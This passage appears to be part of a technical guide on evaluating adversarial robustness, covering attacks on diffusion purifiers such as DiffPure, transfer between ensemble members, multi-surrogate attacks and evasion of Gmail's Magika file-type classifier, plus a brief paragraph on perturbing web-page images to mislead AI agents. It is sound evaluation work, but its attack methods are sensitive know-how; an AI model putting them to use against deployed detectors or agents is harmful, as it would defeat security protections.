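or about 0.006. (This ignores ties, and assumes that the wrong draws all agree on the same wrong label.) The same image is therefore very unsafe in one deployment and very safe in another. A vote only helps while q is below one half. At q = 0.6 a vote over ten draws fails about 63% of the time, and one over 100 draws about 97% of the time.

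A tester can report three figures. Let c(i, x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly on draw i, and 0 otherwise.

- Average robust accuracy is the mean of c(i, x) over all images and draws.
- Worst-case robust accuracy is the mean over images of the minimum of c(i, x) over N draws, so an image counts as correct only if every draw is correct.
- Majority-vote robust accuracy is the share of images for which the most common label over K draws is correct.

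The average applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the worst case applies to one who gets N. The majority-vote figure applies only if the deployed system takes a majority vote, which requires K times as much compute per classification.

Worst-case accuracy also falls without an attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) report in *DiffHammer* that a purifying defence averaged 91% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 77% in the worst of ten draws. Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every input. Against an attacker who kept resubmitting, the random version did worse for every number of noisy copies they tried in the vote, including the 100 its inventors used.

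### How diffusion purification works

Wang and colleagues' measurement used DiffPure, a defence that Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022. It relies on a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images, and processes each input in three stages.

1. It adds noise to the input, computing √α · x + √(1 − α) · z, where z is Gaussian noise. The smaller α is, the more noise there is and the less of the original remains.
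2. It removes the noise gradually. At each step the diffusion model estimates the noise, and the defence subtracts part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. This often takes a hundred steps or more.
3. It passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

If α is 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is about 40 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or five times a perturbation budget of 8/255. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, but the diffusion model then has to redraw whatever detail the noise destroyed. With too much noise, it may redraw a different object. In *ADBM* (2024), clean accuracy fell steadily and robustness rose as the number of noising steps increased.

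Liu and Wei found that purified images end up farther from the clean image than the adversarial examples were. Purification does, however, shrink the region the attacker can reach. If the random draw is fixed, the purifier maps a neighbourhood with an ℓ2 radius of 1.00 into one with a radius of 0.24. If the draw varies, outputs from a single image scatter over a radius of about 3.3, so the defence's own randomness moves the image far more than the attacker can.

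This also explains why BPDA with the identity fails against diffusion purifiers. It was good enough against PixelDefend, an older purifier whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues reduced from a claimed 46% to 9%. But a diffusion model changes even clean images substantially, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows by comparing it with blurring and JPEG compression. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that DiffPure kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against BPDA with 20 draws per step.

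### Getting the gradient through a hundred steps

Attackers therefore need the purifier's real gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory limits and randomness. Memory is the most immediate obstacle, because software normally stores the intermediate results of every calculation to apply the chain rule, and a purifier may run a large network a hundred times for one image. When Du and colleagues stored these results for a related purifier, they could not fit more than 150 steps into their graphics card's memory, even for a single CIFAR-10 image.

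DiffPure's developers approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which needs little memory, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Later testers computed the exact gradient with gradient checkpointing. The attack saves only the image and the noise at each step of the forward pass. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time from the saved image, computes that step's gradient and multiplies it into the running gradient. This keeps memory use on the graphics card constant, but the attack takes about twice as long.

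Reported accuracy fell as the gradients improved. Liu and Wei cite a 2023 estimate of 46.84% by Lee and Kim, and *ADBM* gives 45.83%. Du and colleagues obtained 41.76% on 510 images, using exact gradients and 50 purifications to check each finished example. They also tested a purifier by Hill and colleagues that uses an energy-based model, moving an image in many small random steps towards regions to which the model assigns high probability. That defence had kept 54.9% accuracy under BPDA but kept only 6.08% under exact gradients. Du and colleagues had to retrain it with a smoother activation function for this test, but the retrained version still kept 49.8% under BPDA, so the retraining explains little of the drop.

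Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined earlier implementations and found five faults:

- Testers used too few draws per step, often because their code purified copies one after another instead of in parallel.
- A common software library rounds the time of each denoising step. Code that overlooked this ran the diffusion model at slightly different times on the two passes.
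- Some code didn't reuse the same noise on the backward pass. This hardly affects DiffPure but can mislead attacks on purifiers whose calculations depend on the noise.
- Some purifiers compare the image with the original input as they go and steer towards it. Earlier code ignored the part of the gradient that runs through this guidance.
- DiffHammer's code contained a faulty version of another approximation.

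To measure the effect of these faults alone, Kassis and colleagues kept the old practice of judging each example by one purification. With their corrected gradients, DiffPure's accuracy fell to 48.05% after only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in an earlier study that also used full gradients.

The missing guidance gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The input therefore affects the output only through the part that earlier attack code ignored. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. MimicDiffusion's developers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the gradient and found 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% under majority vote.

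The 2.73% figure slightly overstates the collapse because it takes the worst of 128 draws for each image. An image that fails on just 2% of draws has a 92% chance of failing at least once in 128. It is fairer to compare the original claim with the 25.78% figure, which still supports very little of it.

### DiffHammer and DiffBreak on the same defences

Wang and colleagues argued that EOT itself was part of the problem. Averaging gradients works if one perturbation can fool the model on most draws, but different draws may need different perturbations. Suppose the attacker should raise a pixel on six of ten draws, with a gradient of +1 each, and lower it on the other four, with a gradient of −1.5 each. The gradients sum to zero and the attack stops, although following the first six might have fooled the model on 60% of draws.

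DiffHammer estimates which purification draws share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the classifier's input and backpropagates the result through one representative purification instead of ten. Wang and colleagues tested it on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, purifying each image ten times at every step. Under DiffHammer, DiffPure's accuracy was 42.54% on average and 22.66% in the worst case, compared with 52.73% and 31.05% under PGD with EOT.

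Kassis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack with their corrected gradients on 256 images, also with ten draws. Both studies used the same type of classifier. GDMP is a purifier that adds guidance to DiffPure's process.

| Purifier | Worst case, DiffHammer (%) | Worst case, DiffBreak (%) | Majority vote, DiffBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 22.66 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| GDMP | 27.54 | 7.03 | 16.80 |

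On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with one common classifier kept 12.11% in the worst case and 29.69% under majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues conclude that correct gradients make DiffHammer's weighting unnecessary. When they reran DiffHammer with their own gradient code, under majority vote it beat the plain attack on DiffPure by only three of 256 images and did clearly worse on GDMP. But in the worst case, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the plain attack, a gap of 18 images. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which is harder to accept for a gap this large.

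They also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. According to the theorem, an attack with accurate gradients changes what the diffusion model produces rather than merely evading it. They describe this as modifying the model's parameters, but the attack changes only the input, not the weights. The purifier is one more differentiable network between the attacker and the label, and the attacker can manipulate its output like that of any other. The theorem undermines the idea that the purifier's outputs must always resemble natural images, but it doesn't show how much accuracy will remain under attack.

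### How many attempts the attacker really had

The worst-case figures depend on when the tester counts a failure. In DiffBreak, the attack runs for up to 100 iterations, purifies the current image ten times at each and stops at the first success, so an image may go through up to 1,000 draws. If an image fails on 1% of draws and the attack never raises that rate, it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in ten draws, but will almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000. Repeated testing also inflates the failure rate of majority votes, though less. If each draw fails with probability 0.2, a single vote over ten draws is wrong 0.6% of the time, but at least one of 100 such votes is wrong 47% of the time.

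Du and colleagues object to this kind of counting. They recommend saving the finished adversarial image and testing it on fresh random draws. When they did this with examples from DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57% over 50 new purifications, compared with the published 46.88%.

The 17.19% therefore applies to an attacker who submits every intermediate image ten times, and it is probably too low for one who submits only a finished image ten times. The clean accuracy reported with it, 89.06%, presumably comes from single purifications, since Wang and colleagues found only 77% over ten draws without any attack. Kassis and colleagues are right that testing one purification per image is not enough to assess persistent attackers. A tester can address both concerns by choosing the final image first and then reporting its failure rate over many new draws. Readers can use that rate to calculate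 the risk for the number of attempts their own system allows.

The studies agree much more closely when they combine results across random draws. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 42.54% averaged over draws in DiffHammer, 39.45% by majority vote in DiffBreak and 41.76% over 50 draws in Du and colleagues' tests. Chance could explain these differences, since the samples had only 256 to 512 images. DiffPure's robust accuracy under these attacks therefore seems to be about 40%, well below the 70% first reported.

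### Switching the randomness off

A tester can also separate the effects of randomness and purification by fixing the random seed, so that the same input always gives the same output. Lucas and colleagues advise every developer of a randomised defence to test such a version. The tester can then use attacks that randomness would disrupt, and check them by brute force. In their own check, Lucas and colleagues pick between one and six random directions around an image, try a grid of points along them and run PGD within the same small space. On a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, a single PGD run found 63% of the vulnerable images that any method found, while the grid found 95%.

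When Lucas and colleagues fixed DiffPure's noise, its accuracy under AutoAttack's version of PGD fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two noise patterns raised it to 83%. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising. But they had used the same attack as DiffPure's developers, and the result changes with better gradients. Liu and Wei fixed all the randomness in a similar purifier and attacked it with full gradients. Its accuracy was 23.7%, compared with 59.3% when the randomness was fresh and the attack used EOT.

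They regard the 23.7% as the genuine robustness and attribute the rest to the attack handling randomness poorly. This seems too harsh on the defence. With a fixed seed, the attacker knows which random draw the image will face, and accuracy was 77.4% when they tested examples prepared for one seed on another. An attacker with a single attempt against fresh randomness can't choose the draw, so some of that protection is real, though it shrinks as the attacker gets more attempts. If the developer's code reuses its seed, perhaps for reproducibility, the attacker can prepare for that draw and the 23.7% applies from the first attempt.

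### An attack with smooth changes

DiffPure was still about 39% accurate with majority voting, which Kassis and colleagues attribute to the kind of change that ordinary attacks make. PGD changes each pixel value separately, which tends to produce fine, grainy patterns that the purifier's noise easily hides. A change that varies slowly across the image, such as a gentle shift in shading, is more likely to survive.

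Their low-frequency attack adapts a method for removing hidden watermarks from images. It adds an adjustable change δ to the image and passes the result through a series of filters, each of which replaces a pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Every pixel has its own set of weights, so the attack can alter some areas more than others. The attack then adjusts δ and all the weights to minimise

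loss(x′) + c · max(LPIPS(x, x′) − 0.05, 0).

The first term is low when the purified image gets the wrong label. The second term is zero when LPIPS is at most 0.05, and the attack discards any result above that limit. LPIPS measures the visual difference between two images by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them.

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy under a majority vote over 128 draws. On ImageNet, where memory limited the vote to eight draws, it kept 0% with each of the three classifiers. GDMP kept no more than 0.39% on either dataset.

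These results use a different threat model from the earlier ones. The attack has a perceptual limit but no norm bound, so it can change a pixel value by more than 8/255, and its success doesn't refute DiffPure's original claim for that ℓ∞ budget. The best evidence on that claim is still the figure of about 40%. But a real attacker has no reason to respect an ℓ∞ bound, and DiffPure's developers had also tested it against StAdv, which distorts an image's geometry and has no such bound. The main uncertainty is whether people would notice the changes. Kassis and colleagues took the limit of 0.05 from earlier work and show sample images, but did not run a user study of their own.

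### Purifiers published in 2026

Developers of newer purifiers have adopted some of these lessons. *NADD* (2026) reports tests using PGD with 20 EOT draws, and objects to an older defence that hides the diffusion model's gradients from the attacker, since a white-box attacker would have them. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with EOT is more effective, but it uses AutoAttack with full gradients so that its results are comparable with those of adversarial training. This is reasonable for ranking defences, but a better attack could probably lower the measured accuracy.

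Random defences are also used for AI agents that read web pages. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested one that adds Gaussian noise to the page image, which lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points. The adaptive attacker averaged gradients over only two noise draws per step and prepared two perturbations for each page, one in pixel values and one restricted to low frequencies. The researchers scored each page with fresh noise and counted the worst result from these perturbations and an attack made without knowledge of the defence. Accuracy on 60 web-shop pages fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

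## Measuring transfer between the models of an ensemble

An ensemble's protection depends on how much its members differ, so a tester needs to know how often adversarial examples transfer between them and how often one example fools enough members to change the ensemble's answer.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

An attack on one network uses only that network's gradients, so it isn't obvious why the resulting adversarial example should fool another network with different parameters. Researchers have attributed this transfer to shared features, aligned gradients and similar decision boundaries.

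*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that adversarial examples transfer because models share features. Images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. Because these patterns are in the data, models trained on different samples of it tend to learn similar ones, and a perturbation that alters a pattern misleads every model that relies on it.

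If this is right, two models fooled by the same example should usually give it the same wrong label. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found that, on three ten-class datasets, most of the examples that fooled a second model received the same wrong label from both models. Some received different wrong labels, even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation can contain features of several classes and that models weigh these features differently.

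Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, looked for what the perturbations for different models have in common. They attacked the same images on ten classifiers, averaged the ten perturbations for each image and compared the average with the image's fine detail. The cosine similarity was close to zero for a single classifier but about −0.2 for all ten, so the shared part tends to weaken fine detail. In an image of 150,528 values, the size of the cosine would be about 0.003 by chance. However, the measured similarity accounts for only 4% of the average perturbation's squared length, so most of what the models share remains unexplained.

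The gradient account starts from the fact that a small change δ raises model j's loss by roughly ∇Lⱼ · δ. If the attacker follows model i's gradient for an ℓ2 distance of ε, the rise is about

ε · ‖∇Lⱼ‖ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. When cos θ is 1, the attack works as well as one made on j directly, and when it is 0, there is no effect to a first approximation. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that the gradients of the models it compared were almost orthogonal, although untargeted examples still transferred between them. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, measured a median cosine of about 0.25 between CIFAR-10 models trained at higher learning rates. It fell towards zero at lower rates, and so did transfer.

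Zimmer and Karame build on a bound by Yang and colleagues, which holds for small ℓ2 budgets:

P(attack fools both i and j) ≤ (rᵢ + rⱼ) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²).

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the models' average losses on clean data, and m is the smallest loss either model assigns to a wrong label. B and β are upper bounds on the length of the gradients and how fast they change, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. Lowering S from 1 to 0 reduces the factor multiplying εB only from 2 to about 1.71, so orthogonal gradients rule out little transfer.

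Similar decision boundaries could explain why examples transfer despite nearly orthogonal gradients. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, found that different models' boundaries lie close together in arbitrary directions, not just adversarial ones. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the gap between two models' boundaries is on average smaller than the distance from the inputs to either boundary. If model i's boundary is 2.0 away in some direction and model j's is 2.3 away, a change of length 2.5 in that direction crosses both, whatever the gradients at the starting point.

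*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a related result under a particular model of the data. If two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction d of inputs, the guaranteed probability that some small perturbation fools both is 2d lower than the guarantee for one. Two classifiers that are each wrong 1% of the time disagree on at most 2% of inputs, so the guarantee falls by at most 4 percentage points. This proves that shared perturbations exist, but not that an attack on one classifier will find them.

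*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) describes an objection to the boundary account, which is that transfer often works better in one direction than the other, whereas similarity is symmetrical. Similarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may be a large part of it. The three accounts also overlap, since models that use the same features would tend to have aligned gradients and similar boundaries. None of them predicts the transfer rate for a given pair of models well enough to replace measuring it.

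### The transfer rate and its denominator

Let x′ᵢ be an altered image made on member i. The transfer rate from i to j is

T(i→j) = (number of images in D for which fⱼ(x′ᵢ) ≠ y) / (number of images in D).

The result depends heavily on which images D contains. Suppose members i and j both classify the same 800 of 1,000 images correctly. An attack on i produces adversarial examples from these 800 images. Of these examples, 400 fool i, and 120 of those 400 also fool j. Another 8 fool j but not i. Member j also misclassifies 120 of the other 200 images, with or without the attack.

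| Images in D | Calculation | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| All test images | 248/1,000 | 24.8% |
| Images both members first got right | 128/800 | 16.0% |
| The same, but only where the attack fooled i | 120/400 | 30.0% |

The first rate is misleading because it counts mistakes that j was already making as successes of the attack. The 16% is the share of correctly classified images on which an attacker with access only to i would fool j. The 30% is the chance that an example that fools i also fools j, which is how Waseda and colleagues define their rates.

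For comparing several members, the second choice is better, with D limited to images that every member classifies correctly. All the rates then have the same denominator. With the third choice, each source model has its own set of images, and a weak attack may leave very few. (DEEPSEC's replay had this problem.)

Testing only on a common set of images that every model classifies correctly leaves out the harder images. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet models and found that only 327 of 1,000 images were classified correctly by all of them. The excluded images probably lie closer to class boundaries, so transfer rates measured on the common set may understate transfer on typical inputs.

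### Building the full matrix

To build a transfer matrix for n members, the tester attacks each member separately on the common set and saves the altered images. The tester then runs every saved image through every member and records the predicted labels. The entry in row i and column j is T(i→j), so the diagonal holds each attack's success rate on its own source model. This takes n sets of attacks and n² sets of classifications, but classifying an image takes much less computation than attacking it.

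The models in an ensemble may need images of different sizes. Su and colleagues found that resizing adversarial examples could greatly reduce transfer, so they cropped the images or added a border instead. For a deployed ensemble, the tester should pass each saved image through the system's real preprocessing, since an attacker's images must survive it too.

The next table shows a matrix from *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. Each entry is the percentage of images misclassified. The attack was untargeted PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, run on 500 images that all the compared models classified correctly before the attack.

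| Made on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

The matrix is far from symmetric. Examples made on ConvNeXt-B fool ResNet-50 on 34 of the 500 images, but those made on ResNet-50 fool ConvNeXt-B on only 7. This is partly because ConvNeXt-B is harder to fool in general. Even examples made on ConvNeXt-B itself fool it on only 14.2% of the images, which is its diagonal entry in the matrix. The study corrects for this by dividing each transfer rate by the target's diagonal entry, which gives 21% from ConvNeXt-B to ResNet-50 and 10% in the other direction. This shrinks the gap from about fivefold to twofold.

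The rest of the asymmetry comes from the source model. Su and colleagues found that examples made on VGG-16, an older and simpler network, transferred very well to Inception-v2, while those made on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. A tester who measures each pair in only one direction and assumes the other is the same, or who reports only the average over pairs, could miss the member whose examples transfer best to the others.

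Transfer also depends on the attack, and the attack that best fools its source model may transfer worst. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that an iterative attack fooled its source network more than 99% of the time, while one-step FGSM fooled its source least often. It suggests that success on the source and transfer may be inversely related. In Su and colleagues' untargeted tests, FGSM transferred best and the Carlini-Wagner attack worst, and running an iterative attack for fewer steps improved transfer. More steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model, and a minimum-norm attack stops just past that model's decision boundary.

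A transfer matrix built from Carlini-Wagner examples would make almost any ensemble look diverse. The tester should include attacks designed for transfer, such as those that use momentum, and count an image as transferred if any of them succeeds.

### Targeted and untargeted rates

An untargeted example transfers if the second model gives any wrong label, while a targeted example must produce the label the attacker chose, which is much harder. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested the examples on three other ordinary classifiers. With perturbations of up to 16/255, the OPS attack, which transforms the input to improve transfer, averaged a 71.9% success rate untargeted but only 11.7% targeted. At 4/255, the rates were 14.3% and 0.3%.

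A single rate combining targeted and untargeted transfer would not describe either kind of attack. A high untargeted rate at a large budget can also mean that the change has degraded the image, so that each model makes its own mistake. Degradation is a less likely explanation for targeted transfer, because it would rarely produce one particular label out of a thousand.

Evaluating a voting ensemble requires a third figure: how often both models give an untargeted example the same wrong label. If two members of a three-model ensemble misclassify an example but give it different labels, neither wrong label has a majority. Waseda and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the same-label rate and the overall transfer rate. But in one-step targeted attacks on one dataset, a second model gave around 20% of examples a different wrong label, even when it had the same architecture and starting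 weights as the first. Larger perturbations did not reduce this share.

### Three members and a majority vote

Even a complete matrix of same-label rates doesn't determine how often the vote fails. Suppose members A, B and C decide by majority, and the tester has 100 examples that fool A. Of these, 30 fool B and 30 fool C, all with A's wrong label, and B and C otherwise answer correctly.

The vote fails whenever B or C joins A, so the number of failures is

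30 + 30 − (number of examples that fool both B and C).

The overlap can be anything from 0 to 30, and the matrix doesn't reveal it.

| Members giving the wrong label | No overlap | B and C independent | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 40 | 49 | 70 |
| A and B | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| A and C | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| **Vote fails** | **60** | **51** | **30** |

The same pairwise rates are therefore consistent with any failure rate from 30% to 60%. Treating the failures of B and C as independent gives 51%, but the true figure is probably lower, because some examples transfer more easily than others and one that fools B is more likely to fool C. More overlap between the failures of B and C helps the defender because A has already failed, so one more wrong vote is enough to lose the majority and a third doesn't change the result.

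If the ensemble averages its members' confidence scores, the labels are even less informative. Suppose A gives the wrong class a score of 0.98, while B and C each give it 0.40 and the correct class 0.60. The example fools only A, so it doesn't transfer to B or C, but the average score for the wrong class is 0.59 and the ensemble misclassifies the image.

The tester should run each saved image through the complete ensemble, with its real aggregation rule, and count the failures. If examples were made on models A, B and C in turn, an image counts as broken if any of its three versions changes the ensemble's answer. This gives only a lower bound on the attacker's success, because an attack on the ensemble's joint output may do better.

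### Choosing surrogates

An outside attacker usually has no access to the ensemble's members and must attack a surrogate model instead. Su and colleagues recommend starting with a VGG network, because adversarial examples made on VGG networks transferred better than those from any other family in the study. Most examples from other families transferred well only within their own family. Untargeted examples transferred between ResNets of different depths at a rate close to 100%, so an ensemble of a small, a medium and a large ResNet may behave much like a single model.

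Architecture matters less when the models' training differs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports that earlier work found the same pattern. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates can be much more effective than ordinary ones. At 16/255, PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, whereas PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 6.2% on three of them. The study attributes this to robust models responding to fewer parts of the image, mostly parts that other models also use.

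Each member of an ensemble of adversarially trained models is harder to fool, but an example that fools one may be more likely to fool the rest. In a test on systems that answer questions about images, examples made on one robust image encoder, FARE, fooled a system using another, SimCLIP, 11.6% of the time, almost as often as a direct attack on the SimCLIP system (12.8%). The two systems shared every other component, which makes transfer easier, but examples made with an ordinary encoder in the same position did not transfer to either robust encoder.

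Adversarial examples can also transfer between purifiers. The study attacked a classifier through a short diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, then tested the resulting examples on the same classifier behind other purifiers. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the examples succeeded 63.6% of the time against DiffPure, compared with 7.4% for examples made through a simple averaging filter. Placing different purifiers in front of copies of the same classifier may therefore add little diversity to an ensemble.

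### Adding more surrogates

An attacker can also prepare one example on many surrogates at once by minimising their average loss for a target label t:

minimise (1/N) · Σ L(fᵢ(x′), t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

A perturbation that works on all N models can't depend much on the peculiarities of any one model. The theory in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) supports using more surrogates, and more varied ones. *Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (2018) found that transfer improved with each added model, but by less each time.

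Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured this with up to 64 ImageNet surrogates, using targeted attacks at 8/255 on 100 images. The success rate followed

success = a · log N + c,

so each doubling of N added about the same number of points. Going from 32 surrogates to 64 therefore helped about as much as going from one to two. The constant a depended on the target model and c on many other details of the set-up. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, and results with only a few surrogates varied a lot with the choice of models.

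The approach also worked against defended models, even though all the surrogates had ordinary training. Adding surrogates raised the targeted success rate by more than 30 percentage points against DiffPure and more than 20 against two adversarially trained models. A test with one ordinary surrogate would have missed most of this vulnerability, so low transfer from a single model is weak evidence of robustness.

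Plain averaging stops working when there are many surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary models increasingly cancelled out until the attack stalled. They avoided this with an optimiser that gives more weight to directions shared by the surrogates' gradients. A tester who sees no benefit from extra surrogates should check for this cancellation before concluding that transfer has reached its limit.

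The extra time and memory needed for more surrogates are manageable. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that uses only some of the available models at each step. With two of four surrogates per step, the attack averaged 44.4% success, took 3.1 minutes and used 11.2 GB of memory. With all four at every step, it averaged 45.2% but took 5.4 minutes and used 18.4 GB.

### Magika and hidden preprocessing

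Magika is a small neural network that helps Gmail identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may never reach the PDF scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied how well adversarial examples transfer to Magika from surrogate models. The production model was initially identical to the public one, and a white-box attacker could fool it 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes while keeping the file usable.

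The researchers then tested ways to make the private model differ from the public one. When they retrained it from a new random start, the success rate of examples made on a single surrogate with ten bytes changed fell to 35%. Using more surrogates brought the rate back close to the white-box level.

Hiding the preprocessing also failed. Magika reads 512 bytes each from the start, middle and end of a file, and the researchers let the defender secretly shift these positions and change the lengths. This greatly reduced transfer from a single surrogate. The attacker then trained up to 4,096 surrogates with randomly chosen positions and made examples that worked across them, which raised success above 90%. Sending test files to the target narrowed down the likely positions and reduced the computation needed. Training this many surrogates is practical because Magika is small, but few attackers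 could do the same with large image models.

A secret with far more possible values worked better. Nasr and colleagues scrambled the input with one round of the AES cipher under a secret key and trained the model on the result. An attacker with 512 surrogate models, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time when changing 50 bytes. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with full access or a large query budget could still succeed. The key also only partly meets Carlini and colleagues' conditions for an acceptable secret, because replacing a leaked key requires training another model.

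### Tuning against transfer and query attacks

Defenders can also reduce transfer by changing how they train the members. Zimmer and Karame found that a lower learning rate makes models more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. They attribute this to smoothness, which is how gradually a model's loss changes with the input. A less smooth model has gradients unlike those of typical surrogates, but an attacker who can query it can fool it with a smaller change to the input.

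CIFAR-10 models were trained alone and in ensembles that average their members' logits, then attacked with perturbations of size up to 8/255. The transfer attack used ten surrogates with various architectures and the default training settings, including a learning rate of 0.1. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries.

| System | Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under transfer attack (%) | Accuracy under query attack (%) |
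|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| One model | 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| Seven models, each trained on all the data | 0.1 | 96 | 0 | 40 |
| Seven models, each trained on all the data | 0.0001 | 87 | 52 | 28 |
| Seven models, each trained on a separate share | 0.1 | 86 | 63 | 41 |
| Seven models, each trained on a separate share | 0.0001 | 65 | 61 | 20 |

At the default learning rate, an ensemble of seven models trained on the same data had 0% accuracy under the transfer attack, the same as a single model. Different random starts evidently didn't make the models different enough to prevent transfer. Training each member on a separate share of the data raised accuracy under the attack to 63% but lowered clean accuracy by 10 points.

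Zimmer and Karame also searched 100 combinations of training settings for a compromise. The best seven-model ensemble trained on all the data was 90% accurate on clean inputs, 47% under transfer attack and 46% under query attack. Adversarial training still achieved robust accuracy 21 percentage points higher on average across the set-ups they compared, but it needed much more computation.

The transfer figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the surrogates all used default settings. An attacker who knew about the low learning rate or the divided data could train surrogates in the same way, and copying the defender's methods worked against most of the changes to Magika. The query figures may be too high as well, since AutoAttack gives Square Attack ten times as many queries. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised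 accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20% but cut clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

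## Attacking an ensemble as a single system

Low transfer between members protects an ensemble from an attacker who works on one member at a time, but a white-box attacker can optimise a single input against all the members together. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2020) trained three small CIFAR-10 networks to differ so much that only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another. The ensemble was 91.3% accurate on clean images and 2.2% accurate under PGD aimed at the whole ensemble, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (slightly under 8/255).

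### Why members that differ still fail together

A transfer rate measures how often a change chosen to fool member i also fools member j, but not whether some other change would fool both.

Suppose the M members of an ensemble have orthogonal gradients, each of length G, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ε. Following one member's gradient raises that member's loss by about εG and leaves the others unchanged, so transfer looks like zero. Following the sum of all the gradients raises every member's loss by about

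εG/√M.

With three members, that is 58% of what an attack on one member alone would achieve, and with eight it is 35%. This helps the defender about as much as cutting the attacker's budget to the same percentage. It is seldom enough, because ordinary networks fail at budgets much smaller than the usual ones. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary three-member ensemble was 1.1% accurate at a budget of 0.01.

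Gradients that point in opposing directions would help the defender more. Three gradients oppose each other most evenly when they are 120 degrees apart. They then cancel exactly, and no small step raises all three losses. A step can still raise two of the losses, each by half as much as an attack on that member alone would, and fooling two of the three members can be enough to fool the ensemble.

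### The joint loss for each aggregation rule

The attacker's loss depends on how the ensemble combines its members. Let p_m be the probability that member m gives to the correct class y, z_m its logits, and L_m = −log p_m its own cross-entropy loss. If the ensemble averages probabilities, the joint loss is

L_prob = −log[(1/M) · Σ p_m],

and its gradient is a weighted sum of the members' own gradients:

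∇L_prob = Σ w_m∇L_m, where w_m = p_m / Σ pₖ.

The weights are smaller for members that are already wrong, but the attack can still concentrate on those members because ∇L_m almost vanishes when member m is nearly certain of the right answer. Suppose the attack has fooled member A, which now gives the correct class a probability of 0.01, while B and C each give it 0.9999. A's weight is only 0.005, but B's and C's gradients contain a factor of 1 − p, or 0.0001. A therefore contributes about 100 times as much to the joint gradient as B or C does, so PGD keeps attacking mainly A and has little effect on the other two.

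If the ensemble averages logits, the joint loss is

L_logit = −log softmax((1/M) · Σ z_m)_y.

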